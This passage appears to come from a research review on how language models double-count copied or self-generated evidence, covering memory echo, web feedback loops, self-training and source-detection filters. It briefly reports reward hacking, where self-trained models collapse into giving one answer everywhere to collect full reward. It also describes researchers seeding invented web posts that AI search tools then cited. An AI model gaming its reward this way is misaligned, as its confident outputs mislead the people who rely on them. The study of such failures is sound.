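Being able to write out a calculation probably matters. In a later run on 998 of the cases, the models had a new instruction to give only the answer. The number of these cases on which Haiku came within a tenth of a point fell from 375 to 75. The two runs were done at different times, so the instruction may not be the only reason for the drop.

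### Why obeying a count-once rule can make answers worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once, and some memory systems apply the same idea by keeping one record per source. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. This is correct when the reports are copies, but when they are independent, it discards four good reports out of six. If all six reports are "yes" and the odds start even, the rule gives a 77.5 percent probability of yes instead of the correct 97.6 percent.

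The study measures error by *mismatch*, the average squared gap between an answer and the exact posterior across the cases. The rule's own mismatch, which a program can calculate without running a model, is 0.044 for independent reports, 0.023 and 0.012 for the two middle levels, and 0 for copies.

| Model | Answers that matched the rule, independent reports (of 744) | Change in mismatch, independent reports | Change in mismatch, copies |
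|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | +0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | +0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | −0.014 | −0.003 |

A positive change means that the instruction made the answers worse. Opus and Sol obeyed it every time. Since their answers had been almost exact without it, they gave up correct answers for the rule's less accurate ones. For any model that follows the rule exactly,

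$$\text{change in mismatch}=\text{rule's mismatch}-\text{model's earlier mismatch}.$$

This explains why the same instruction both harmed and helped Haiku. With independent reports, Haiku's earlier mismatch was 0.014 and the rule's is 0.044, so following the rule should increase Haiku's mismatch by about 0.030. With copies, its earlier mismatch was 0.031 and the rule's is 0, so following the rule should reduce it by about 0.031. Both predictions are very close to the measured changes.

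Luna improved even though it mostly did not follow the instruction. In 164 of its 165 matches, the rule's answer was the prior, which Luna tended to give anyway. In the 415 cases where the rule's answer differed from the prior, Luna matched it once. But the instruction moved Luna's answers away from the prior often enough, and roughly in the right direction, to reduce its mismatch from 0.079 to 0.065. Ranking the four models only by whether they followed the instruction would put Opus and Sol first and Luna last, although Luna was the only one that the instruction helped on independent reports.

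Some of the damage came from the particular rule used to count each source once. Another such rule, which gives each source one vote decided by the majority of its reports, has a mismatch of 0.019 on independent reports, less than half as large. Shao and colleagues also tried the more careful note about copies and original reports, which contains no numbers and no instruction to discard anything. It never raised any of the four models' mismatch by more than 0.0002, but it reduced Haiku's mismatch on copies by only 0.003, a tenth of the count-once rule's reduction.

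Outside such an experiment, nobody knows the exact posterior. An engineer can still use questions with known answers to compare a model's Brier scores with and without an instruction. Averaged over enough questions, the difference between the two scores equals the difference in mismatch, because both scores include the same irreducible uncertainty.

### How records and sources affect a model's choice

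Models usually have less information about their sources than Shao and colleagues provided. In a search system, for example, the model may see only a list of records, whose number depends on the program that splits documents into records. To test how much this number matters, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words in support of one answer, either as one record or as four.

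Splitting text from one document into four records raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Some of this effect was due to formatting, because four records need more headings and identifiers than one. In a control that matched the headings, number of slots and total length, the effect kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 1 and 13 points.

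The models weren't necessarily wrong to respond to the number of records. They couldn't see where the words had come from, and four records often do mean four sources. In these tests, the false information came from the record boundaries, so the natural place to correct it is the program that drew them.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues gave less consistent results. Four texts in different styles restated the same advertising brief for a fictional product. Presenting them as four records instead of one raised support for the product by 27, 18 and 10 points in three models, but lowered it by 4 in Mistral-7B. Merging four independent test reports into one record lowered support in three models and raised it slightly, on average, in Qwen3-8B. The effect on Qwen3-8B depended on the order of the records. Merging lowered its support by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the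 reverse order.

Models can respond strongly to independence when the text makes it explicit. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models fictional cases in which sources disagreed about a fact. In one test, messengers passed on observations without adding any of their own. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a single report changed the rate of choosing the supported answer by 2 percentage points, having a second messenger pass on the same observation changed it by 6, and giving the second messenger a separate observation changed it by 59. The same step from a shared observation to separate ones changed GPT-5.4's rate by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.

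But a model's response in one setting doesn't predict its response in another. A different test varied the sources' past accuracy and the quality of their evidence as well as their independence. In that test, independence changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the accuracy records of two sources that disagreed, GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time. It may therefore have decided most cases in that test by past accuracy, which left little for independence to change.

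Qwen3.8-27B showed the same gap between recognising and using information that GPT-5.5 showed with the medical papers. It identified the source with the better track record 99.5 percent of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. Prompts could reduce such gaps in some models. Adding a written rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 25 to 64 points. With the same rule, track records still had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's choices, though its sensitivity to shared observations rose from 36 to 58 points.

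Because these cases have no exact posterior, they can show whether models distinguish shared observations from separate ones, but not whether the models weight each correctly.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a model already leans towards an answer when it receives outside evidence. For example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. Across 12 models, a wrong answer was more persuasive if the model already leaned towards it. Some models also adopted answers that they had rejected when asked to check them separately. On one set of logic problems, they did so 93 to 100 percent of the time.

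Kawada and Kellis also report that repeated pieces of evidence have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. This is compatible with the studies in which models overcount, because effects can diminish whether a model overcounts or undercounts. Suppose a first report adds 1 to a model's log-odds and a second adds 0.5. If the second report is a copy of the first, it should have added nothing, so the model has double counted. The model has undercounted if the second report is independent and equally reliable, because it should then have added 1.

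### Does telling the model about the dependence help?

The results for Opus and Sol are far better than those for GPT-5.5 on medical papers or for the small models with split records. One possible reason is that Opus and Sol had exact information about how the reports depended on one another.

For the strongest models, this probably explains part of the difference. GPT-5.5 stopped over-crediting papers when it had an explicit rule. Shao and colleagues also reran 998 of their cases, replacing the numbers with a verbal level of dependence. Opus and Sol had both come within a tenth of a point of the exact posterior in all 998 cases, but Opus now did so in only 319 and Sol in 435. Both models still took dependence into account, and many of the misses were unavoidable because a phrase can't determine a probability to a tenth of a point. The researchers added this test after seeing the main results,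 and they ran Opus through a different service than before.

A plain statement that reports are copies helps less reliably. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, one version of the prompt said that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. Gemini Flash accepted nearly every false claim without this note, but with it accepted 79 percent of the false claims supported by three copies and 20 percent of those supported by ten. When the reports had different wording, Flash still accepted 97 percent despite the note. The note made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2.

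Copies of a report made the models more likely to call invented claims true even when they could answer "unsure", so the effect wasn't caused by forcing them to choose between true and false. With one report, phi4 called the claims true 33 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent with three copies. Gemini Pro's rate rose from 11 to 59 percent with three copies, and to 100 percent when the three reports were worded differently.

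Statements about sources can also make a model discount evidence that it should count. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and others, 2026) compared models' answers with exact posteriors for independent sensors. According to Shao and colleagues, who cite the study, source statements could reduce the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or about 1 to 3 percentage points for a probability near 50 percent. Opus and Sol made a much larger error of this kind when the count-once rule required them to ignore independent reports.

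Disclosure can't explain all the disagreements, because Haiku, Luna and the two open models had the same full information as Opus and Sol. Most of the models that failed despite clear information were small or ran without reasoning, so they may have been unable to do the calculation or had no chance to work through it. This is a guess, and the studies are hard to compare because they used different models and measured different things, such as a label, a choice between two answers or a stated probability. Two tests, on the wire-story copies and the kidney papers, gave the same models the same reports with and without an explanation of the reports' shared origin. The explanation helped some models but not others.

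### When several models agree

A model's prompt can list which documents share a source, but a panel of models can have a common source of error that no document shows. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, for example, separate readings of one memo tended to contain the same mistakes. Using models from different companies does not necessarily solve this. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

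Better models may not solve the problem either. According to Shao and colleagues' summary, *Correlated errors in large language models* (Kim and others, 2025) found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their designs and providers differ. These models make fewer mistakes, so they are usually right when they agree. But when one is wrong, the others are more likely to repeat its mistake than independent models would be, so the user is less likely to see a disagreement that might have warned them.

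Correlated errors can also make a majority vote choose the answer less likely to be right. Suppose models A and B always give the same answer to yes-or-no questions and are right 70 percent of the time. Model C makes its errors independently of them and is right 75 percent of the time. A and B always form the majority, so the panel is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who knew that A and B were duplicates would follow C whenever it disagreed with them, and would be right 75 percent of the time. They could also be more confident when all three models agree, because those answers are right 87.5 percent of the time.

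*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) criticises standard voting for treating all answers equally, and proposes methods that also use higher-order information. In the example, that would include how often A and B agree. But frequent agreement alone doesn't justify a lower weight, since two excellent models will also agree often because both are usually right. Justifying a lower weight requires evidence that the models agree more often than their accuracy would predict, and estimating this usually requires either questions with known answers or assumptions about how errors arise.

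Letting models discuss a question before they vote can strengthen a shared error. According to Kawada and Kellis, a model is most easily persuaded by the wrong answers it was already inclined to give. In a panel of similar models, those are the wrong answers the other members are most likely to propose. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found in *The Deliberative Illusion* that facts can get lost in discussion and that agents' positions can become more alike. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among models that answered separately. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, for instance, discussion removed most of the spread between answers but almost none of the shared error.

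If the designer knows which evidence the agents share, the panel can sometimes correct for the overlap exactly by subtracting the extra copy, as in the lake stations example. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tested this kind of correction in a task where agents monitor a machine. The correction gave the exact joint probability for all 32 possible combinations of observations with each of two Qwen models as the agents.

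The correction works only when the agents' private readings are conditionally independent, given the state of the machine and the evidence they share. It can't recover information that matters only in combination. If one agent knows the shape of a plug and another knows the shape of the socket, neither can tell whether they fit, and both might report a 50 percent chance. Combining the reports still gives 50 percent, even though the agents together know enough to answer. In a similar compatibility task, *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* found that corrected pooling got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60. Passing on the original evidence avoids this loss, but the receiving model must then work out which documents share a source.

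## How do a system's own outputs return to it as evidence?

Sometimes the system's own earlier answer is the source that several documents share. A language model's answers can return to it through people who repeat them, its stored notes, web pages and training data. Predictive policing software also receives data that it helped produce, but a language model's answers are harder to recognise because they usually come back reworded and mixed with other material.

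### Memory

Many AI assistants save notes about a conversation and search them later. Suppose a shopping assistant once recommended keto bars, and the same customer now wants low-carb frozen vegetables. The assistant finds its note about the keto bars and saves a summary of it. The next search returns both the note and the summary, which look like two reasons to recommend keto bars because their dates and wording differ.

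In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading or writing causes this build-up. They took 190 questions from four existing test sets and stored a wrong answer to each. One question was where a woman named Caroline had moved from. The right answer was Sweden, but the stored answer was "abstract art", taken from another question.

Li and colleagues then tested each question with three histories in four memory systems: A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem. In the first history, the memory stored the wrong answer once. In the second, the test program also searched for that answer six times without saving anything. In the third, the program saved a new note repeating the answer after each of the six searches. All three memories then received the same verified correction.

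They measured the build-up with *echo density*, the share of the search results that the old claim and its descendants occupy. Results near the top of the list count for more:

$$\text{echo density}=\frac{\sum_r w_r b_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r},\qquad w_r=\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}.$$

Here $r$ is a record's position in the list, $b_r$ is 1 if the record descends from the old claim and 0 otherwise, and $s_r$ is how similar its meaning is to that of the original, from 0 to 1. With four results, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. If only the top result comes from the old claim, the echo density is 1/2.56, or 0.39.

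The table gives the results with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model that answered. Ranges cover the four memory systems.

| History | Echo density before the correction | Old answer given after it | Right answer given after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored once | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Stored once, read six times | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Read six times, with a new note each time | 0.93 | 19.5–23.2% | 64.2–68.4% |

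With the new notes, the old claim filled almost the whole list of results, and the correction didn't remove it. Reading alone made no difference, as the echo density stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 during 30 further searches with no writing. A list of five results with the correction at the top and the old claim in the other four places would score at most 0.66. Doyle's truth maintenance system would have suspended the copies together with the claim they came from.

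Li and colleagues propose a three-step remedy. First, it groups notes that descend from the same source into a family and shows the model only one note from each family. Second, it stops showing the model any family that a verified correction contradicts, though the family stays in storage. Third, it tells the model to prefer verified facts and checks the draft answer against them. Accuracy rose from 82.5 to 92.0 percent with DeepSeek and from 78.2 to 91.6 percent with Kimi K2.6.

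Only the first step concerns double counting, and it wasn't responsible for the gain. Li and colleagues also tested the steps separately with DeepSeek:

| Version | Right answers | Old answers |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| One note per family | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Corrections replace old families | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Both of these | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Both, with verified facts given priority | 91.2% | 3.1% |
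| Full remedy, with the final check | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Showing one note per family, without any other change, reduced accuracy by 17 points. A single copy of a wrong note is still wrong, and the rule can also remove notes that the model needs. The improvement in accuracy came mainly from giving the model the verified answer. Showing one note per family could still be useful, because counting a source once should mainly affect the model's confidence, and the experiment measured only accuracy.

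The figures without the remedy also understate the problem. They match the average of the model's accuracy with the read-only history (98.4 percent) and its accuracy with the history containing new notes (about 67 percent).

The full remedy needs a reliable correction. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8 to 21.2 percent. It also lowered accuracy in travel planning, from 78.5 to 69.0 percent, because the model lost useful context and had not been adopting old answers there anyway. It raised accuracy by about 26 points in shopping and medical questions, where old answers were a problem.

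These results show what repeated writing can do, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, because the test program supplied the wrong answers and the copies. It also supplied the family labels, which an assistant can have only if it records where each note came from when saving it. With that record, an engineer can calculate the echo density of real searches, or count how many results descend from the assistant's own answers.

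### People

A model's answer can also come back through a person. Suppose a technician reads in a model's answer that a valve is probably open. The technician tells a colleague, who later writes to the model that the valve is open. Because the message has a new author and new wording, the model may treat it as independent evidence.

People absorb a model's judgements. In a 2025 study by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy. They answered "sad" 53 percent of the time, a slight bias. An algorithm trained on their answers labelled the faces "sad" 65 percent of the time. People who then worked with the algorithm became more likely to answer "sad" themselves. If their answers were used to train another algorithm, it would learn from data that the first one had made more biased.

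In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train models not to count such returning reports. In one example, the probability that a valve is open starts at 65 percent. Ava has made eight correct measurements and two incorrect ones, and now reports that the valve is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it without making a measurement.

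If every level of reliability was equally likely before Ava's ten measurements, her next one has a 75 percent chance of being right. Her report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the valve is open from 65 to 85 percent. Cleo's message should not change that probability. A second measurement, by someone else with the same record as Ava, would raise it to 94 percent. A model would also arrive at 94 percent if it counted Cleo as that second person.

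The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on thousands of such cases. Each case came in several versions, with different combinations of relayed and new reports. For comparison, they gave other copies ordinary training on the correct probability for seven versions of each case.

Their own method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, also taught rules that connect the versions. A relayed report must not change the model's log-odds. A new measurement must change them by the correct amount, even if relayed reports came first. If $z$ is the model's log-odds and $t$ is the correct log-odds, the second rule is

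$$z(\text{relays and new report})-z(\text{relays})=t(\text{new report})-t(\text{no new report}).$$

Every version also includes an original measurement. A third rule is that the order of two new measurements must not matter. Training penalised the model for breaking any of these rules.

To test the result, Huang and colleagues gave each model a chain of eight relayed reports, each quoting the model's own previous score. With ordinary training, Qwen's log-odds changed on average by enough to move a belief from 50 to 73 percent. With the new method, the average change was enough to move it only from 50 to 52 percent. The results for Phi were similar.

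A model that ignored every new message would also pass this test. The researchers therefore compared two reports with the same author and stated result, one repeating an earlier report and the other based on a new measurement. They calculated how closely the difference in the model's response followed the correct difference, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 means no relation. Ordinary training gave 0.03 for Qwen and 0.07 for Phi, so these models hardly distinguished a copy from a new measurement. The new method raised the scores to 0.78 and 0.77. Its errors on new measurements were about the same as with ordinary training, so the models had not stopped responding to new evidence.

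They also simulated a loop in which a more confident model gets repeated more often. Let $p$ be the model's probability that the answer is yes. Its confidence is $c=|2p-1|$, which is 0 at 50 percent and 1 at certainty. The simulated people's trust $\tau$ and the number of times they repeat the model's answer, $m$, follow the rules

$$\tau_{\text{new}}=0.6\tau+0.4c,\qquad m=1+\min(2,\lfloor 3\tau_{\text{new}}c\rfloor),$$

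where the half-brackets mean rounding down. If trust starts at 0.8, a model that is 90 percent sure has its answer repeated twice, and one that is 60 percent sure has it repeated once. Each of the three rounds added one report from the model and these repetitions, without any new measurement.

After ordinary training, the average change over the three rounds was large enough to raise a 50 percent belief to 79 percent in Qwen and 75 percent in Phi. The new method reduced these figures to 59 and 52 percent. Because the models stayed less confident, the simulated people also repeated them less often, about 4.5 times instead of 5.4 for Qwen.

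This simulation involved no real people, and the researchers chose the rule for trust. The models also had exact information about who had copied whom, whereas a user who repeats something a colleague got from a chatbot may not know where it came from. The training also carried over poorly to unfamiliar numbers. When the starting probabilities and track records had values absent from training, the new method reduced errors in updating by only 11 percent for Qwen and 14 percent for Phi, compared with 69 to 92 percent when other features of the cases were unfamiliar.

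A developer could measure how often real users repeat a model's claims back to it by asking them where they got a claim, or by comparing their messages with the model's earlier answers. A match doesn't prove that the user copied the model, because both could have got the claim from the same news report.

### The web

A model's answer can also become a web page that the same model or another one later finds in a search. The page has its own address, title and date, and often a human byline, so it looks like an outside source.

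The best-known case is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's AI model Grok and launched in October 2025. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited it. Storyboard18, relaying The Verge, later reported a count by the marketing company Ahrefs. In a set of 13.6 million prompts, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 answers, or about 2 percent, and cited English-language Wikipedia about 2.9 million times.

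Grokipedia draws on Wikipedia, so an answer that cites both may count one article twice. When Grokipedia launched, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was generating articles with material from Wikipedia and that many of them credited Wikipedia at the end. According to Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, 83 percent of 10,000 Grokipedia pages had above-average similarity to their Wikipedia counterparts. This is weaker evidence of copying, since two articles on the same subject would resemble each other even if neither had copied.

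A copied article can also keep an error after the original is corrected. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any article had changed since 24 April. Among 34,519 pages with suggested edits, none showed a decision in the three months before their analysis. If Wikipedia corrected a fact in May, a Grokipedia article copied from it would still have had the old version in August, much as the assistant's memory kept old notes after a correction.

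DiResta and Robertson also cite a March 2026 count of citations across several AI systems, which found about 356,000 to Grokipedia and roughly 25 million to Wikipedia. Grokipedia is a small part of what these systems cite, and most of the AI-written pages they find are on other sites.

Researchers at Fudan University tested whether AI search tools would use new AI-written pages, as described in Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. They used ChatGPT to draft posts about an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", then edited the posts and published them on sites where anyone can post. Before publication, none of the ten tools returned anything informative about the concept. Within a week, eight of them had cited the posts.

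ChatGPT, one of the eight, linked to the posts in 7 of 20 answers from the first day it cited them to the end of the week. It was therefore using text it had helped to write as an outside source. Grok linked to the posts in 30 of 32 answers.

The posts also contained invented names and numbers, so the researchers could tell when a tool repeated content from them. Grok did so in 53 percent of its answers and ChatGPT in 10 percent. Perplexity linked to the posts in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated an invented detail. Counting links alone would therefore overstate how much the posts influenced some tools.

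The tools picked up much less from the posts on the other two topics. None of the four English-language tools cited posts about an invented keyboard, and only Perplexity cited posts about whether AI would replace junior programmers. AI-written pages may have more influence on topics that nobody else has written about, but the three topics differed in several ways, so the test can't establish this.

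To find out how common AI-written sources are in ordinary answers, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. They collected 26,266 different cited pages, extracted text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified about 16 percent as AI-generated. The rates differed between tools:

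| Tool | AI-generated share of cited sources |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share is probably higher. Pangram flagged none of 200 texts by people, but it missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion here, the overall figure would be about 23 percent. But people may have written some of the missed articles, and more than a quarter of the cited pages couldn't be read.

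Blocking a few large sites would remove few of these pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 97 percent of the AI-generated sources came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. The mix of sources can also change quickly. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that government health, research and regulator sites have risen in ChatGPT's American citation rankings while explainer sites have fallen.

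For comparison, Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* describes a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 490,000 web pages. In July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release. Pew and the audit used different samples and methods, so the difference between Pew's 10 percent and the audit's 16 percent doesn't show that search tools prefer AI-written pages.

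Neither percentage measures double counting, because people also copy existing material, and an AI-written page can report a new observation. To measure it, an auditor would have to trace the cited pages back to their evidence roots, which none of these studies did on a large scale.

### Training

A model's outputs can return in a more lasting way if developers train it on them. In *self-training*, a model answers questions that came without correct answers, and the training program then treats the model's answers exactly as it would treat an expert's answer key.

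A common method is to ask the model each question many times and train it on the majority answer. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions. The model is right in 60 percent of its attempts on 70 of them and in 40 percent of its attempts on the other 30. A single attempt is right 54 percent of the time, but the majority answer over many attempts is right on 70 of the 100 questions. If training succeeds, the model will give the majority answer every time, so its accuracy will rise from 54 to 70 percent.

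This improvement is real, but it happens only once. In the next round, the majority answers are the same 70 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so the model can learn nothing more from them. The model's agreement with itself has risen from 60 to 100 percent. Anyone who uses that agreement to measure confidence will be certain of every answer, although 30 percent are wrong.

The false confidence comes from turning a 60–40 split into a definite answer. If the model trained on the split itself, it would keep giving each answer with the same probability as before.

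*TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reported that rewarding a mathematics model for agreeing with its own majority answers more than doubled its score on a competition test. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025) reported that such training could at first match training on correct answers. With long enough training, however, accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to get the full reward by giving the same answer to almost every question, whether or not it was right.

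Some of the early gains may also have little to do with the majority answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a model from the same Qwen family at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did not have this effect on most other models. The training seems to have brought out skills that the Qwen model already had.

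Developers can detect the problem by testing the model on questions whose answers they know and never use for training. If the model's answers become more consistent while its accuracy on these questions stays the same or falls, further training is only adding confidence. An outside check can also make self-training useful for longer. If a model writes programs and trains only on those that pass a test, each test result is new evidence from outside the model.

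Training on generated text can also make a model forget, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

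When each model learns from text written by the previous one, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 100 mentions a rare disease, and each model learns from 100 sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease, and then no later model can learn about it. Common material replaces the rare facts, so the models' text becomes less varied and makes the world look more uniform than it is.

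Shumailov and colleagues found that the decline was much smaller when 10 percent of the original data stayed in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new text is normally added to the old text instead of replacing it. They proved for a simple statistical model that the error then stays below a fixed limit.

A calculation with people's heights gives the same result. A statistician measures 100 people and estimates the average height, with an error variance of $v$. She then generates 100 artificial heights around her estimate and calculates a new average. If each new set replaces the last one, every generation adds another $v$, so the error variance after ten generations is $10v$. If she keeps all the data, each new set has less influence than the one before, and the error variance is

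$$v\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{100}\right)\approx1.55v.$$

Keeping the original data limits the error variance of the statistician's estimate to about $1.64v$, however many generations she adds. But she now has 1,000 heights. If she treats them all as real measurements, she will report an error variance of $v/10$, which is more than 15 times too small, because she is counting the same 100 people repeatedly.

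Later results differ partly because researchers ask different questions. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small fixed share of artificial data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because a model's error can stay bounded without shrinking. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as discarding all the original data.

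However, a model can't learn about later events from old data, so developers need new text from the web. Pew estimates that more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release show significant signs of AI authorship. Keeping a copy of the older web reduces the damage to what models already know, but it doesn't help developers identify which new pages contain new observations.

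## Can a shared origin be detected from the reports alone?

Suppose a developer finds two new web pages that list the pharmacy as open on the holiday. Neither page cites a source. She knows such listings are right 70 percent of the time, but she doesn't know whether the second site's staff called the pharmacy or copied the first page.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proves that no rule for combining the two listings can be right in both cases. From even odds, as calculated earlier, the correct posterior is 0.700 for a copy and 0.845 for an independent listing. The rule has the same input either way, two listings that say "open", so it must give the same answer either way. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.772, which is wrong by about 0.072 in both cases. Any other answer is further from one of the two correct values. For reports that are right with probability $p$, the smallest unavoidable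 error is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)}{2[p^2+(1-p)^2]}.$$

Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least the gap between the correct values. With two reports, the unavoidable error is largest, about 0.075, when each report is right roughly three times in four. The error grows with the number of reports. Five agreeing listings justify either 0.700 or 0.986, so any single answer is off by at least 0.143 in one of the two cases.

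The developer can still be right on average if she knows how common copying is. Suppose half of all such pairs are copies. Two copies both say "open" 50 percent of the time, and two independent listings do so 29 percent of the time, so agreement alone raises the probability of copying to 63 percent. The posterior is then 0.63 × 0.700 + 0.37 × 0.845, or about 0.753. This estimate is calibrated over many pairs, although it is too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one. Similar wording or a shared typing error could raise the probability of copying further, as Bara accepts.

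### Filters that compare wording

A text-similarity filter is a common way to avoid counting copied reports more than once. It converts each report into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups reports whose numbers are close, and counts each group as one report. Bara tested whether such a filter groups reports by wording or by shared origin.

A small language model estimated the revenue of each of 200 fictional companies four times, either all from one memo or each from a separate memo. A program then left the estimates unchanged but replaced the model's explanations with template text, in one version where the four read alike and another where they read differently. In an earlier design, the model itself wrote in different styles, but this changed how accurately it read the memos.

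A perfect filter would find one group when the reports shared a memo and four when they didn't, a difference of 3, and wording would not affect its count. In the test, changing whether the reports shared a memo changed the average count by 0.040, which could have been chance, and changing the wording changed it by 1.425.

The filter wrongly merged 62 percent of the pairs of reports that came from different memos but read alike, and wrongly separated 85 percent of the pairs that came from one memo but read differently. Bara tried every similarity threshold that would have changed the grouping, and none brought both error rates below 85 percent. Because of these mistakes, the filter's 95 percent ranges contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often when reports from one memo read differently than when they read alike, even though the evidence and the estimates were the same.

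Ancestry had a tiny effect partly because of the test's design. The templates contained nothing specific to any memo, so the filter couldn't have detected which memo a report came from using the text it compared. Real reports usually keep some traces of their source, such as names and figures. The test does show how strongly the filter depends on wording and how much harm that can do.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* measured how well filters work on real news. Its first detector splits the opening of each article into overlapping sequences of five words and links two articles if they share enough sequences. It linked 18.9 percent of 200,000 articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the false matches came from shared login pages and other standard text, which a program can remove before comparing articles.

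This detector linked 92 percent of reprints to their originals even after the researchers removed the agency credit and cut the last third of each reprint. But it linked none of the rewrites by three language models, which produced 200 each. Changing one word can break five sequences, so changing every fifth word leaves no five-word sequence intact, even if the rewrite keeps every fact.

A second detector measures what share of the people, places and organisations named in an article are missing from an earlier, similar one. Reporters who do their own work usually add new names, while rewrites rarely do. When an independent report was compared with an AI rewrite, the independent report had the larger share of new names 98 to 99 percent of the time. Two other measures of similarity did about as well. However, the new-name test recognised only 17 percent of articles that real newsrooms had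 derived from a shared source, perhaps because journalists add local details when they adapt a story.

Even imperfect detectors can help. In a simulation with planted false claims, the researchers gave phi4 only one report from each detected group. The share of false claims it accepted fell from about 60 percent to 9 percent for copies and 14 percent for rewrites. The share fell only to 34 percent when the rewriter added invented details, which a program that counts names treats as new reporting. Outlets that agree on a false story without copying one another remain an unsolved problem.

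A program can find a source more easily when it has a collection of possible sources to search. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to trace each AI-written scientific paper back to the two to four papers a language model had assembled it from. The best system searched 100,000 papers using one sentence at a time, and its first ten results contained 85 percent of the sources on average. Numbers can also help identify a source, because language models rarely change them when they paraphrase. But the organisers had selected generated papers that kept recoverable traces, so an ordinary rewrite may be harder to trace. The method also can't find a source outside the collection, such as a telephone call or a private message.

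### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can also be a sign of copying. Independent sources tend to agree on the truth, but they are unlikely to make the same rare mistake. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) expresses this idea as a calculation.

Suppose two websites list the years in which local museums opened. An independent site is wrong 20 percent of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over ten plausible wrong years. If one site copies the other, it copies 80 percent of its entries and researches the rest. For any museum, the probabilities are:

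| The two entries | If the sites are independent | If one site copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct year | 0.640 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| Same wrong year | 0.004 | 0.161 | × 40.2 |
| Different years | 0.356 | 0.071 | × 0.2 |

The method detects copying mainly through the second row, where both sites give the same wrong year. Two independent sites are both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2, and they then choose the same wrong year one time in ten, which gives 0.004. A copier repeats the other site's mistake with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and coincidental matches raise the total to 0.161.

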